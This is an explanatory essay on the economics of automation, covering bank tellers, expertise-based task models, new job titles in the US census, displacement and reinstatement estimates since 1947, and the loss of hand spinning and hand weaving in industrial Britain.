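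The new branches made up for most of the lost urban jobs, but not all of them. With 65% of the staff in each branch and 43% more branches, the total was 93% of the original number. Breaking even would have taken 54% more branches rather than 43%. The figures therefore don't show that cash machines created teller jobs, although people sometimes cite this case as proof that they did. Banks also had another reason to expand, because in the 1980s and 1990s American states and then Congress lifted most of the limits on where they could open branches.

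The growth in teller jobs did not last. In an older edition of *Tellers*, its profile of the occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed that growth to new branches and noted that branches were closing as customers moved to online and mobile banking. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two thirds. Only 4% of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer. The bureau counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects the number to fall 13% by 2035.

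Cash machines and banking apps both took over routine transactions, but cash machines increased demand for branches by making them cheaper to run, while apps reduced it by giving customers a substitute for visiting. Bessen states in a footnote that his model of demand works only if a product has no close substitutes, or if their prices change little. Cotton and steel met that condition well enough for him to fit his curves, but bank branches stopped meeting it once customers could bank on their phones.

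### Who can do the work that is left

Bessen also noticed that counting cash became less important to the teller's job, and that tellers spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial services. He concluded that the remaining tasks had become more valuable, but automation can also leave people with the parts of a job that anyone could do.

In the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo, each task goes separately to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson instead assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks in it that machines can't do. Some tasks are hard to hand over to someone else. For example, a travelling consultant has to keep track of their own receipts because nobody else knows what each expense was for.

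They also rank tasks by expertise, the specialised ability a task requires. A worker can do any task up to their own level of expertise, but none above it. The hardest task left to people therefore determines who can enter the occupation, and the fewer people qualify, the higher its pay.

In the formal model, expertise runs from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along the scale. An occupation's rank, ϕ, is the level of its hardest task. It includes every expert task from 0 to ϕ, plus an amount θ(1−ϕ) of generic work, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and no machine can. Machines can do all expert tasks up to a level I, so their share of the occupation's tasks is

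min(ϕ, I) / (ϕ + θ(1−ϕ))

Let θ be 1.5 and let I rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The effect on two occupations is as follows.

| Occupation's rank | Machines' share of tasks | Share of workers able to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% to 45% | 20% to 20% |
| 0.4 | 23% to 31% | 60% to 100% |

The higher-ranked occupation loses more tasks, but its pay rises because its workers produce more and are still scarce. The lower-ranked occupation loses fewer tasks, but these include the last of its expert ones. Anyone can now do the job, so more workers enter and pay falls to the level of other work that needs no expertise. As machines improve further, employment in the lower-ranked occupation slowly shrinks again. In this model, automation always raises total output and always leaves someone worse off.

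The prediction is unusual because pay and employment should move in opposite directions. Relative to the rest of the economy, an occupation that comes to require more expertise should pay more and employ fewer people, and one that comes to require less should pay less and employ more. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two clerical jobs that computers changed a great deal.

| | Employment, 1980 and 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 and 2018 |
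|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving part of their work, which requires training. Software took over the more demanding parts of inventory clerks' work, such as noticing when an item's price had fallen below the government support price, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing.

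### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise for thousands of tasks. They reasoned that people use specialist words only when ordinary ones would take too long. Two economists who meet at a conference will say "elasticity" at once, but if they meet on an aeroplane they will use plainer language until each finds out what the other does. If a government description of a job contains rare words, the job probably involves things that most people don't deal with.

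They took word frequencies from a guide for teachers covering 140,000 English words in 60,000 samples of text. Its index is

10 × (log₁₀U + 4)

where U is roughly how often a word appears per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. The adjustment matters for a word like "pernicious", which is rare but turns up in writing on many subjects and so says little about anybody's profession. Autor and Thompson subtracted the index from 100, so that rarer words score higher, and averaged the scores over each task and then over each occupation.

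The measure makes some odd mistakes. "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" is a physicist's task, but it scores low because it consists of common words. "Mop" is rare in print, so the measure uses a list of words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds to correct such cases. Dental assistants still score as more expert than financial managers, who earn more than twice as much. Overall, though, the scores track pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about a sixth more in 1980 and about a third more in 2018. Part of the link remains after accounting for education.

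Next they compared the 1977 and 2018 task descriptions to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching cards and started entering data into computer systems. About two thirds of the lost tasks were routine, meaning they followed explicit steps, compared with a sixth of the new tasks.

The results for 303 US occupations fit the predictions. Between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with pay nearly a fifth higher. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with employment about 5% lower over a decade. Separately, occupations that gained tasks, whatever the tasks' difficulty, tended to gain both pay and jobs, as one would expect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. For pay, it mattered little whether expertise rose because occupations lost easy tasks or gained hard ones.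 The evidence on new tasks is too imprecise to tell whether the same is true of employment.

The patterns are clear but weak. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2.3% of the variation in employment growth. The data also measure the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, whereas in the model the hardest task sets the barrier to entering the occupation.

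To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay rose in occupations whose routine tasks had been the easy ones and fell in those whose routine tasks had been the hard ones, which may help explain why wages in routine jobs have not fallen as consistently as employment. The matching result for employment was close to zero until they left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators and lathe operators. They left these out because, in their model, every occupation keeps some work machines can't do, so the employment result applies only where a substantial part of the job survives. They also had to exclude bank tellers, because every teller task in the 1977 descriptions was routine and removing them all would have left nothing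 to measure.

### Scarce clerks or satisfied demand

A simpler possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that businesses want only so much bookkeeping, and so need fewer clerks when each clerk is more productive. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, though they acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. If the labour needed for each set of accounts halved and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment would fall by 29%, close to the actual fall of 31%.

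Pay is harder to explain this way. A fall in demand for clerks should lower their wages or leave them flat, but real pay rose by 39%. A boom in warehousing could explain why the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, but it should also have raised their pay, which fell by 13%. There must have been a change in who could do these jobs, or in who was doing them.

The two explanations can also work together. If firms needed fewer accounting clerks and kept the most capable ones, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who holds a job from changes in what the job pays, but their data were not precise enough to do so with confidence. The case of accounting clerks is therefore good evidence that the remaining tasks matter, but weaker evidence that the number of clerks fell because qualified people were scarce rather than because there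 was less work.

### The weakest link

When only one task is left to people, their work can also become more valuable because everything else depends on it. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name for a 1993 model in which the qualities of all the steps in a process multiply together, so one badly done step spoils the whole product.

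If a process has ten steps and people do each at 90% quality, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or 35% of the best possible. Raising one step to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points. If machines do the other nine steps perfectly, the same improvement adds 9 points. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor made the general point that when every step is essential, making some of them cheaper or more reliable almost always makes the others more valuable.

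*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, which raises their combined quality by a factor of (4/3)³, or 2.37. The firm then produces more even if the machine does its task only 43% as well as the worker did. If the machine is 80% as good, output rises by 90%, which leaves room for the worker's pay to rise. In real work, quality doesn't keep rising in proportion to time, but the mechanism doesn't depend on strict proportionality.

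Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace, because these measures add up automatable tasks as though each were independent. An occupation with 80% of its working time exposed may still depend entirely on the remaining 20%.

Radiology is the most common example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years software would read scans better than they could. According to the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and the United States is short of radiologists. Besides looking for abnormalities, radiologists check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, talk to colleagues and sign the report.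 These remaining tasks may have protected the job, but an ageing population also needs more scans, so the shortage alone doesn't show that they did.

When the task left to people is a weak link, it becomes valuable, but it may not employ many of them. In Gupta and Kumar's example, one reviewer does very valuable work in place of fifty bookkeepers, but clients would have to buy fifty times as much bookkeeping to keep fifty reviewers employed. The weak-link argument is strongest where each product or customer needs a person's own time, as a patient with an ambiguous scan does.

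Workers can also lose tasks that they do better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Handing work from software to a person and back takes time, so a firm may leave a step inside a chain to AI even though a person would do it better. A bookkeeper who is good at spotting duplicate invoices could lose that task if software does the steps just before and after it. The paper's data fit this pattern, as people are more likely to give a step to AI when AI also does the steps next to it. The order of tasks therefore matters as well as their number, and ten exposed tasks in a row are easier to automate than ten scattered among tasks that need a person.

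Who gains within a workplace depends on how skills are distributed. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to workers who each do two tasks. Firms in the model bring together people with similar total output, so a worker who is better than a colleague at one task tends to be worse at the other. For example, one colleague might do the first task at 90% quality and the second at 40%, while the other does the reverse. Output is the product of the two qualities, so both produce 0.36. If a machine does the first task perfectly, they produce 0.4 and 0.9, and are no longer equal. Across the whole labour market, people who are good at one task may well be good at both, and the same machine could narrow the gaps between workers. A trial inside one company can therefore give the wrong impression of how automation affects inequality more widely.

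Bundling tasks together protects a job least when the job has few tasks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that introducing AI into an organisation is expensive, so a firm has more reason to do it when it can automate the whole job and save the whole salary. A whole job is easier to automate when it consists of only two tasks, like that of the elevator operator, who mostly worked the controls and the doors.

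## New work: where it comes from and whether it keeps pace

Once a machine does a task more cheaply than a person, the task rarely goes back to people. If automation were the only change, workers' share of national income would fall steadily, and people would crowd into a shrinking range of activities. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that the labour share has instead risen in some decades and fallen in others, and that the variety of jobs has grown even as farming, textiles and mining lost workers. They attribute both facts to new work, meaning job titles and tasks that did not exist in an earlier period.

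### What a new task does to wages

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task for people raises N and restores some of the labour share that automation takes away, whatever the value of σ. It also changes output, and the changes in labour share and output both affect wages.

In the ten-task economy from earlier, a half-price machine took over one of the six labour tasks and cut wages by 12.5%. Suppose somebody then invents a new task for people that replaces one of the five machine tasks at half its cost. Workers now spread over six tasks instead of five, and machines over four instead of five, so output changes by a factor of

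[(5/6)⁶ × (5/4)⁴ × 2]^(1/10) = 1.05

The labour share returns from 50% to 60%, so the wage rises by a factor of 1.05 × 1.2, or 1.26.

| Change | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine takes over a labour task at half the cost | +5% | 60% to 50% | −12.5% |
| A new labour task replaces a machine task at half the cost | +5% | 50% to 60% | +26% |
| Both | +10% | 60% | +10% |

After both changes, wages have grown exactly as much as output. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to explain the long periods of fast wage growth and stable labour shares, when there was plenty of automation but new tasks made up for it. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians but also created jobs for web page designers and search engine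 optimisers.

The result depends on people being better than machines at the new task, which AI may make less common.

### New titles in the census

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Coders look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 job titles to find the right occupation. When they keep seeing a title that matches nothing in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Lin showed that additions to official lists of titles could serve as a record of new work.

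In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended that record to cover 1940 to 2018. They compared each index with the one before it, first using software and then by hand, and removed titles that only reworded an old one. For example, "software applications developer" did not count because the index already had "software developer". About half of their examples come from new technology, and the rest seem to come from changes in tastes, incomes and population.

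| Index | From new technology | From other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Airplane designer | Tattooer |
| 1970 | Engineer, computer application | Mental-health counselor |
| 1990 | Circuit layout designer | Conference planner |
| 2000 | Artificial intelligence specialist | Amusement park worker |
| 2010 | Wind turbine technician | Sommelier |
| 2018 | Cybersecurity analyst | Drama therapist |

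Job titles enter the index late. American restaurants had sommeliers well before 2010, but too few for the Census Bureau to list them separately from other servers. To measure the delay, the economists looked up the titles in digitised books and found that the typical title entered the index in the decade when books used it most or the decade before. The Bureau also rarely deletes old titles, so the index cannot show which kinds of work have disappeared.

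On this evidence, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that entered the index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The 60% figure is very approximate because the census publishes headcounts for occupations, not for individual titles, and the economists followed Lin in assuming that workers divide evenly among an occupation's titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work.

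It is easier to establish where new work appears than how much of it there is. Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, including middle-paid factory and clerical ones. After 1980, they became much rarer in middle-paid occupations. New work for college graduates moved into the professions, while new work for people without a college education moved mostly into low-paid personal and health services.

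### Which inventions create new work

An invention can replace what workers do or add to what they produce. *New Frontiers* tries to tell these apart across eight decades of patents by comparing the patents' text with descriptions of work. It treats a patent as potentially automating an occupation's work if it resembles the task descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and as potentially augmenting the work if it resembles titles in the census index, which name what occupations and industries provide. It keeps the closest 15% of matches and gives more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

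The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a patent for storing confidential information augments the work of computer systems analysts and automates that of billing clerks. Occupations with many patents of one type also tend to have many of the other, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980. The method therefore relies on occupations where exposure to the two types differs. Between 1940 and 1980, elevator operators and telegraph operators had much more exposure to automating patents than to augmenting ones, while bookkeepers had slightly more exposure to augmenting patents.

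An occupation with 10% more exposure to augmenting patents gained about 2% more new job titles over a decade. Among occupations with similar exposure to augmenting patents, exposure to automating patents had no clear effect on new titles.

These correlations could instead arise because growing occupations attract both inventors and new titles. The economists therefore isolated the part of patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, defining a breakthrough as a patent that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Inventors in the 1960s are unlikely to have anticipated the job market of the 1980s, so this is a reasonable way to test for causation. The results for new titles were similar.

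The same method gives the effect on employment. The figures below show how much faster or slower an occupation's employment grows per decade when its exposure to each type of patent doubles.

| Period | Twice the augmenting patents | Twice the automating patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–2018 | +2.5% | −2.9% |
| 1940–1980 | +3.6% | −1.9% |
| 1980–2018 | +1.9% | −3.5% |

Augmentation seems to have become weaker and automation stronger after 1980. The estimates for the earlier period have wide margins of error, and the −1.9% is not distinguishable from zero. Simpler comparisons that leave out the breakthroughs show the same shift more precisely, but they are weaker evidence of cause. The economists consider their measures too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

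The emergence of new work depends on demand for an occupation's output as well as on technology. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new job titles. They had not been falling behind in the previous two decades, which suggests that the imports were responsible. New titles appeared faster where changes in the age of the population raised demand, particularly in care and personal services such as practical nursing.

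### Counting people instead of titles

The 2026 study replaced the assumption of even division with a count. Autor and colleagues got access to the job descriptions that workers wrote in the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey, from 2011 to 2023. They matched each description to the closest title in the index, and did the same for the full 1940 and 1950 censuses, whose individual records are now public.

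By one estimate, 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs that entered the index after 1970. The older method, which would have put the figure at about one in three, overstates new work because new titles take years to fill with workers. The 60% estimate for titles added since 1940 is therefore probably too high too, though perhaps by less, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to fill.

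New work goes disproportionately to the young and the educated. Workers under 30 are the most likely to do it, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Among otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than people who stopped at high school. People in cities are also more likely to do it than people in rural areas. The age and education patterns were much the same in 1950, when new work was concentrated in factories and offices. A displaced worker in their fifties is among the least likely to get one of the jobs that, in the model, make up for the loss.

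### What new work pays

Workers in new jobs earned about 17% more than other workers in 2011–2023, mostly because new job titles cluster in well-paid occupations. Among people in the same occupation, industry and county with similar education and other characteristics, the gap was 1.8%.

The premium varies widely around this small average. The table shows the premium in 2011–2023 by the period when a title entered the index, again comparing similar workers.

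| Title added | All new work | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.8% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | About 0 | −1.3% |

Autor and colleagues attribute the pattern to scarcity. When a job is new, few people know how to do it, so employers pay extra. The premium shrinks as others learn. It is larger for technology-linked work because that work usually takes more training. Becoming an artificial intelligence specialist, for example, is probably harder than becoming a conference planner.

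The snapshot can't show that any given job's premium shrank, since titles from the 1970s may never have paid much. But older titles have a lower premium in both the technology-linked group and the other group, and it would be an odd coincidence if newer titles were inherently better paid in both. The decline could come from falling demand for old skills or a growing supply of people who have them, and the data don't separate the two. According to the study's conclusion, the technology premium is more durable. This fits the titles from 1980–2000, where the technology-linked group keeps a larger fraction of the newest titles' premium, but titles from the 1970s have no premium in either group.

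People who take new jobs may have earned more anyway. To test this, the economists followed individuals from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. People who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar people who had not, whether or not they were still doing new work. The difference remained when the economists also accounted for each person's 1940 earnings. Workers seem to have learned something in new jobs that employers kept paying for.

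### Wartime factories

Autor and colleagues used the large factories that the United States government financed during the Second World War to test whether a burst of demand creates new work. They compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, excluding the main manufacturing centres and the neighbours of the chosen counties.

In 1940 the two groups of counties had the same share of workers in new jobs. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap was about twice as large within manufacturing. Technology-linked job titles accounted for 85–90% of the difference. People who already lived in the counties with plants in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work in 1950, so newcomers don't explain the result.

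The government did not choose the sites at random, but a causal reading is credible because there was no gap in 1940. The effect is modest, since 7.2% of workers nationally held jobs in 1950 that had been added since 1930, and the plants raised the share in new jobs by about a twentieth of that level.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Job titles show that new work exists and roughly who does it, but not whether it makes up for automation. To study this, Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their breakdown of the wage bill to industry accounts. They first set aside growth in output and shifts of activity between industries, such as the move from farms to factories between 1850 and 1910. That leaves changes in the labour share within each industry.

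They then divide the change inside each industry into two parts. One is the substitution effect, the response to changes in the cost of workers relative to machines. In percentage terms it equals

(1−σ) × (1−sᴸ) × g

where g is the growth of the wage relative to the rental price of machines, after adjusting both for productivity. Whatever this formula leaves unexplained is the change in task content.

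Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 57% over five years, a 5% fall. If g is 10% over the same period and σ is 0.8, the substitution effect is 0.2 × 0.4 × 10%, or +0.8%. The change in task content must then be −5.8%, a little over 1% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo would count this negative remainder as displacement, and a positive one as reinstatement. Adding up the industries, weighted by their wage bills, gives total displacement and reinstatement for the economy.

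| Effect on labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | −0.01% | −0.35% |

Displacement and reinstatement cancelled out in the first period. In the second, the net loss added up to about 10% of labour demand over thirty years. About two thirds of the deterioration came from faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and one third from slower reinstatement. Productivity growth also slowed, so the gains that usually offset displacement were smaller.

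### Other explanations for the same numbers

The near balance between displacement and reinstatement before 1987 is weaker evidence than it seems that new work kept pace with automation. According to NBER, the labour share did not change significantly in those years, and under this method a stable labour share almost guarantees that the two effects cancel. Random fluctuations in labour shares would produce the same balance, because the method counts every fall as displacement and every recovery as reinstatement.

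Acemoglu and Restrepo answer this doubt by comparing their estimates with separate evidence on automation and new tasks in each industry. The estimates show a larger shift against labour in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and a shift towards labour in those with more new job titles. Random errors would not follow this pattern, so the check supports the view that the remainders contain real information about tasks, though it can't confirm the exact percentages.

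The five-year rule treats an industry as either automating or creating tasks in any five-year period, but not both. If software removes 3% of labour's tasks in banking while new compliance work adds 2%, the method records 1% of displacement and no reinstatement. This understates both effects but leaves the net figure correct. The net loss of 0.35% a year is therefore more reliable than the separate estimates of 0.70% for displacement and 0.35% for reinstatement.

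Markups are a more serious problem because they affect the net figure. A markup is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its costs. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages and $40 for machines, and sells the product for $110. Its labour share is 60/110, or 55%. If it faces less competition and raises the price to $120, the share drops to 50%, even though workers and machines still do the same tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would count the whole drop as displacement. If prices across the economy rose about 11% relative to costs over thirty years, that would be enough to produce the entire net loss after 1987.

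Weaker bargaining power could have a similar effect, depending on how unions and firms bargain. If a union sets the wage and the firm then decides how many people to hire, a weaker union means a lower wage, which is counted in the substitution effect. If workers instead receive part of the profits on top of what their work adds, losing that part lowers the labour share, and the fall is counted in the remainder. Bargaining and automation are also hard to separate, because firms have most to gain from automating jobs that pay such premiums.

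In a later study, Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and measured how many tasks each group lost to automation and gained from new work between 1980 and 2016. A 10% loss of tasks was associated with a 12% fall in relative wages. A 10% gain in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% rise in relative wages and 26% more hours worked per person. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67–84% of the differences in wage growth between groups, while changes in markups accounted for much less.

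This is good evidence that tasks matter for who gained and who lost. It is weaker evidence about the labour share, because a rise in markups that hurt every group equally would not show up in a comparison between groups. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that tasks explain more of the decline in the labour share since 1987 than markups do.

### Whether new work has slowed down

The patent results support Acemoglu and Restrepo's account without using labour shares. They also show augmentation losing strength after 1980 and automation gaining it. The headcounts are harder to reconcile with that account. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held jobs added over the previous two decades. In 2011–2023, 18.3% held jobs added over about five decades. Both the share and the period are about two and a half times as large. By this rough measure, new work is arriving about as fast as it did in the middle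 of the twentieth century. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into the match, because workers don't move into new titles at a steady rate and some titles fade.

Both findings could be true if new jobs are as common as before but do less to raise labour's share of income. Changes in the kinds of new work partly support this explanation. Technology-linked titles, which carry the larger premium, made up 46% of new work in 1950 and 33% in 2011–2023. For people without a college education, new work has also shifted from factories and offices towards services that usually pay less.

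## When a machine replaces a whole trade: hand spinning and hand weaving in Britain

During the Industrial Revolution, the period of mechanisation that began in the 1760s, machines replaced two British trades that were far larger than elevator operation. Spinning machines put hand spinners out of work from the 1770s, and power looms did the same to hand weavers in the decades after 1815. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the first loss led to the second, because cheap machine-made yarn raised weavers' pay and their high pay made it profitable to replace them.

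### The end of hand spinning

Spinners twist wool, cotton or flax fibres into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom to make cloth. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, 8% of the population, spun by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming. Women fitted it around other jobs and relied on it most in the months when there was no farm work for them.

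*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives the hours of labour it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton. The mule in the table is a machine that spins many threads at once.

| Method | Hours per 100 pounds |
|---|---|
| Hand spinning, early 1700s | Over 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| 100-spindle mule, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |

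Machines took over cotton first, then wool and flax. Demand for cotton rose strongly as its price fell. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in 1791–95 to 300 million in 1831–35, and the number of people in cotton-spinning mills rose from 60,000 in 1788 to 133,000 in 1833. For the mills, this was the growth phase in Bessen's account of cloth. But cotton made up only about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s, and most places that lost hand spinning had no mill nearby to replace it.

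According to Schneider, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs created directly by the new technology in 1851, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. He concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have needed to find other work. His count of factory jobs probably covers spinning alone, since by Acemoglu and Johnson's figures cotton factories of all kinds employed 331,000 people in 1850, or about 1.6% of a population of 21 million, which is still far below 8%.

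Spinners attacked machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines, which may be the first proposal for a tax on automation.

### What the parishes reported

Britain had no national unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get in particular places. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from such sources.

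Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and reported spinning in more than half of the places he had information about. In 1797 Frederick Eden surveyed the condition of the poor and found work scarce or seasonal in only a handful of places. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published parishes' answers to its questions. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and 19%, partly overlapping with the 34%, reported seasonal work. Some parishes blamed the loss of spinning, although the commission had not asked about it.

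Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, though in one the work was scarce or irregular. More than 40% had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20% reported seasonal work.

According to a pamphlet of about 1794, *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning* (reproduced by Fordham University), men and boys who combed wool might find another trade, but a labourer's wife with small children had to work at home. Without spinning, she had no work except when farmers wanted her in the fields.

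### What the parish replies leave open

The replies are strong evidence that work for women had become scarce, but they are not enough to calculate an unemployment rate. The percentages are shares of parishes, so a village counts as much as a town, and a reply of "little work" could describe ten women or two hundred.

The replies also do not show how many former spinners found other work. Textiles could have absorbed only some of them. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) quotes an estimate that the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Cotton factories employed another 126,000 people by then. Even if former spinners had taken all of these new jobs, they would have filled fewer than 330,000, less than half the number lost. Domestic service, farm work and other trades must have taken some of the rest, but nobody counted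 them.

Other changes made rural families poorer in the same decades. The introduction to *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850* describes how enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private farms, took away the grazing, small plots and firewood that women had used to help support their families. More of them had to seek day labour on farms. Threshing machines removed much of farm labourers' winter work, and population growth rose from about 0.4% a year before 1770 to 1.1% over the next fifty years. Schneider's matched places also went through these changes. Half of them had little work for women in 1834, but Young had recorded spinning in somewhat fewer than half, so either he missed some spinners or the shortage of work also had other causes.

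The parish replies describe a shortage of work rather than of women willing to do it. This counts against some historians' argument that women chose to leave paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. Allen agrees with Schneider that the machines caused large-scale technological unemployment. He adds that much of the poverty contemporaries saw among farm labourers came from the loss of their wives' earnings.

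### The weavers' golden age

For about thirty years, only hand weavers could turn the flood of machine-made yarn into cloth. A merchant typically supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid the weaver by the piece. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, uses this to work out what weavers earned:

weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − cost of its yarn − merchant's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

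In 1768 weavers and building labourers in Manchester earned similar amounts. Weavers pulled ahead in the late 1790s and, apart from a brief dip, stayed ahead for about twenty years. Allen writes that they earned two or three times a labourer's pay in this golden age, though his cloth prices imply a smaller average premium of roughly 60 pence (a quarter of a pound) a week for 1800–14. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners.

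### A slow machine that paid

The clergyman Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s, spent about £30,000 on improving it and never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded in 1803, though his loom was slower than a hand weaver. Allowing for stoppages, a good weaver sent the shuttle across the cloth 65 times a minute and the loom 35 times.

Horrocks's loom could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to tend it for less than a hand weaver earned. It also relied on the dressing machine, another invention of 1803, which coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom. This saved so much preparation that one weaver with an assistant could run two looms.

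Allen calculated that, at the prices of 1800–14, a power loom had to run at 38 crossings a minute to earn its owner a 15% return, close to the 35 at which factories began to use it. If weavers had earned no more than building labourers, he calculated, cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279, and a loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to earn the same return, or about 80 without the dressing machine. Power looms did not reach 64 until around 1820.

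Ulster was close to Lancashire and had a large linen industry, and power looms could weave linen with only small changes. But Ulster's manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s because wages were so low. After the Famine cut the population, wages rose and the power loom spread, as Zeira's model would predict.

Ulster is good evidence that wages determine when firms adopt a machine, but weaker evidence about why anyone invented it. Cartwright worked on his loom in the 1780s, and by the end of that decade weavers earned about as much as labourers. High pay therefore better explains why Horrocks's loom was profitable than why people started building power looms, and Allen's suggestion that the power loom might never have appeared without the golden age goes too far.

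Allen similarly argues that spinners' rising wages encouraged inventors to replace them with machines. Humphries and Schneider (2019) dispute this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, finding that spinners' wages did not rise in the eighteenth century. Allen has replied that much of their evidence on spinners' output came from schools and charities, which took on unusually slow workers. The two sides disagree about why the machines were invented but agree that the machines destroyed the spinners' work.

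### How the weavers' pay collapsed

Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the statistics on the cotton industry, most of which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

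Hand weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while factory workers' pay was about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Weavers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a week's income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food, such as flour, potatoes or meat, in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25. They were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but employers' accounts and the wage records also show a decline.

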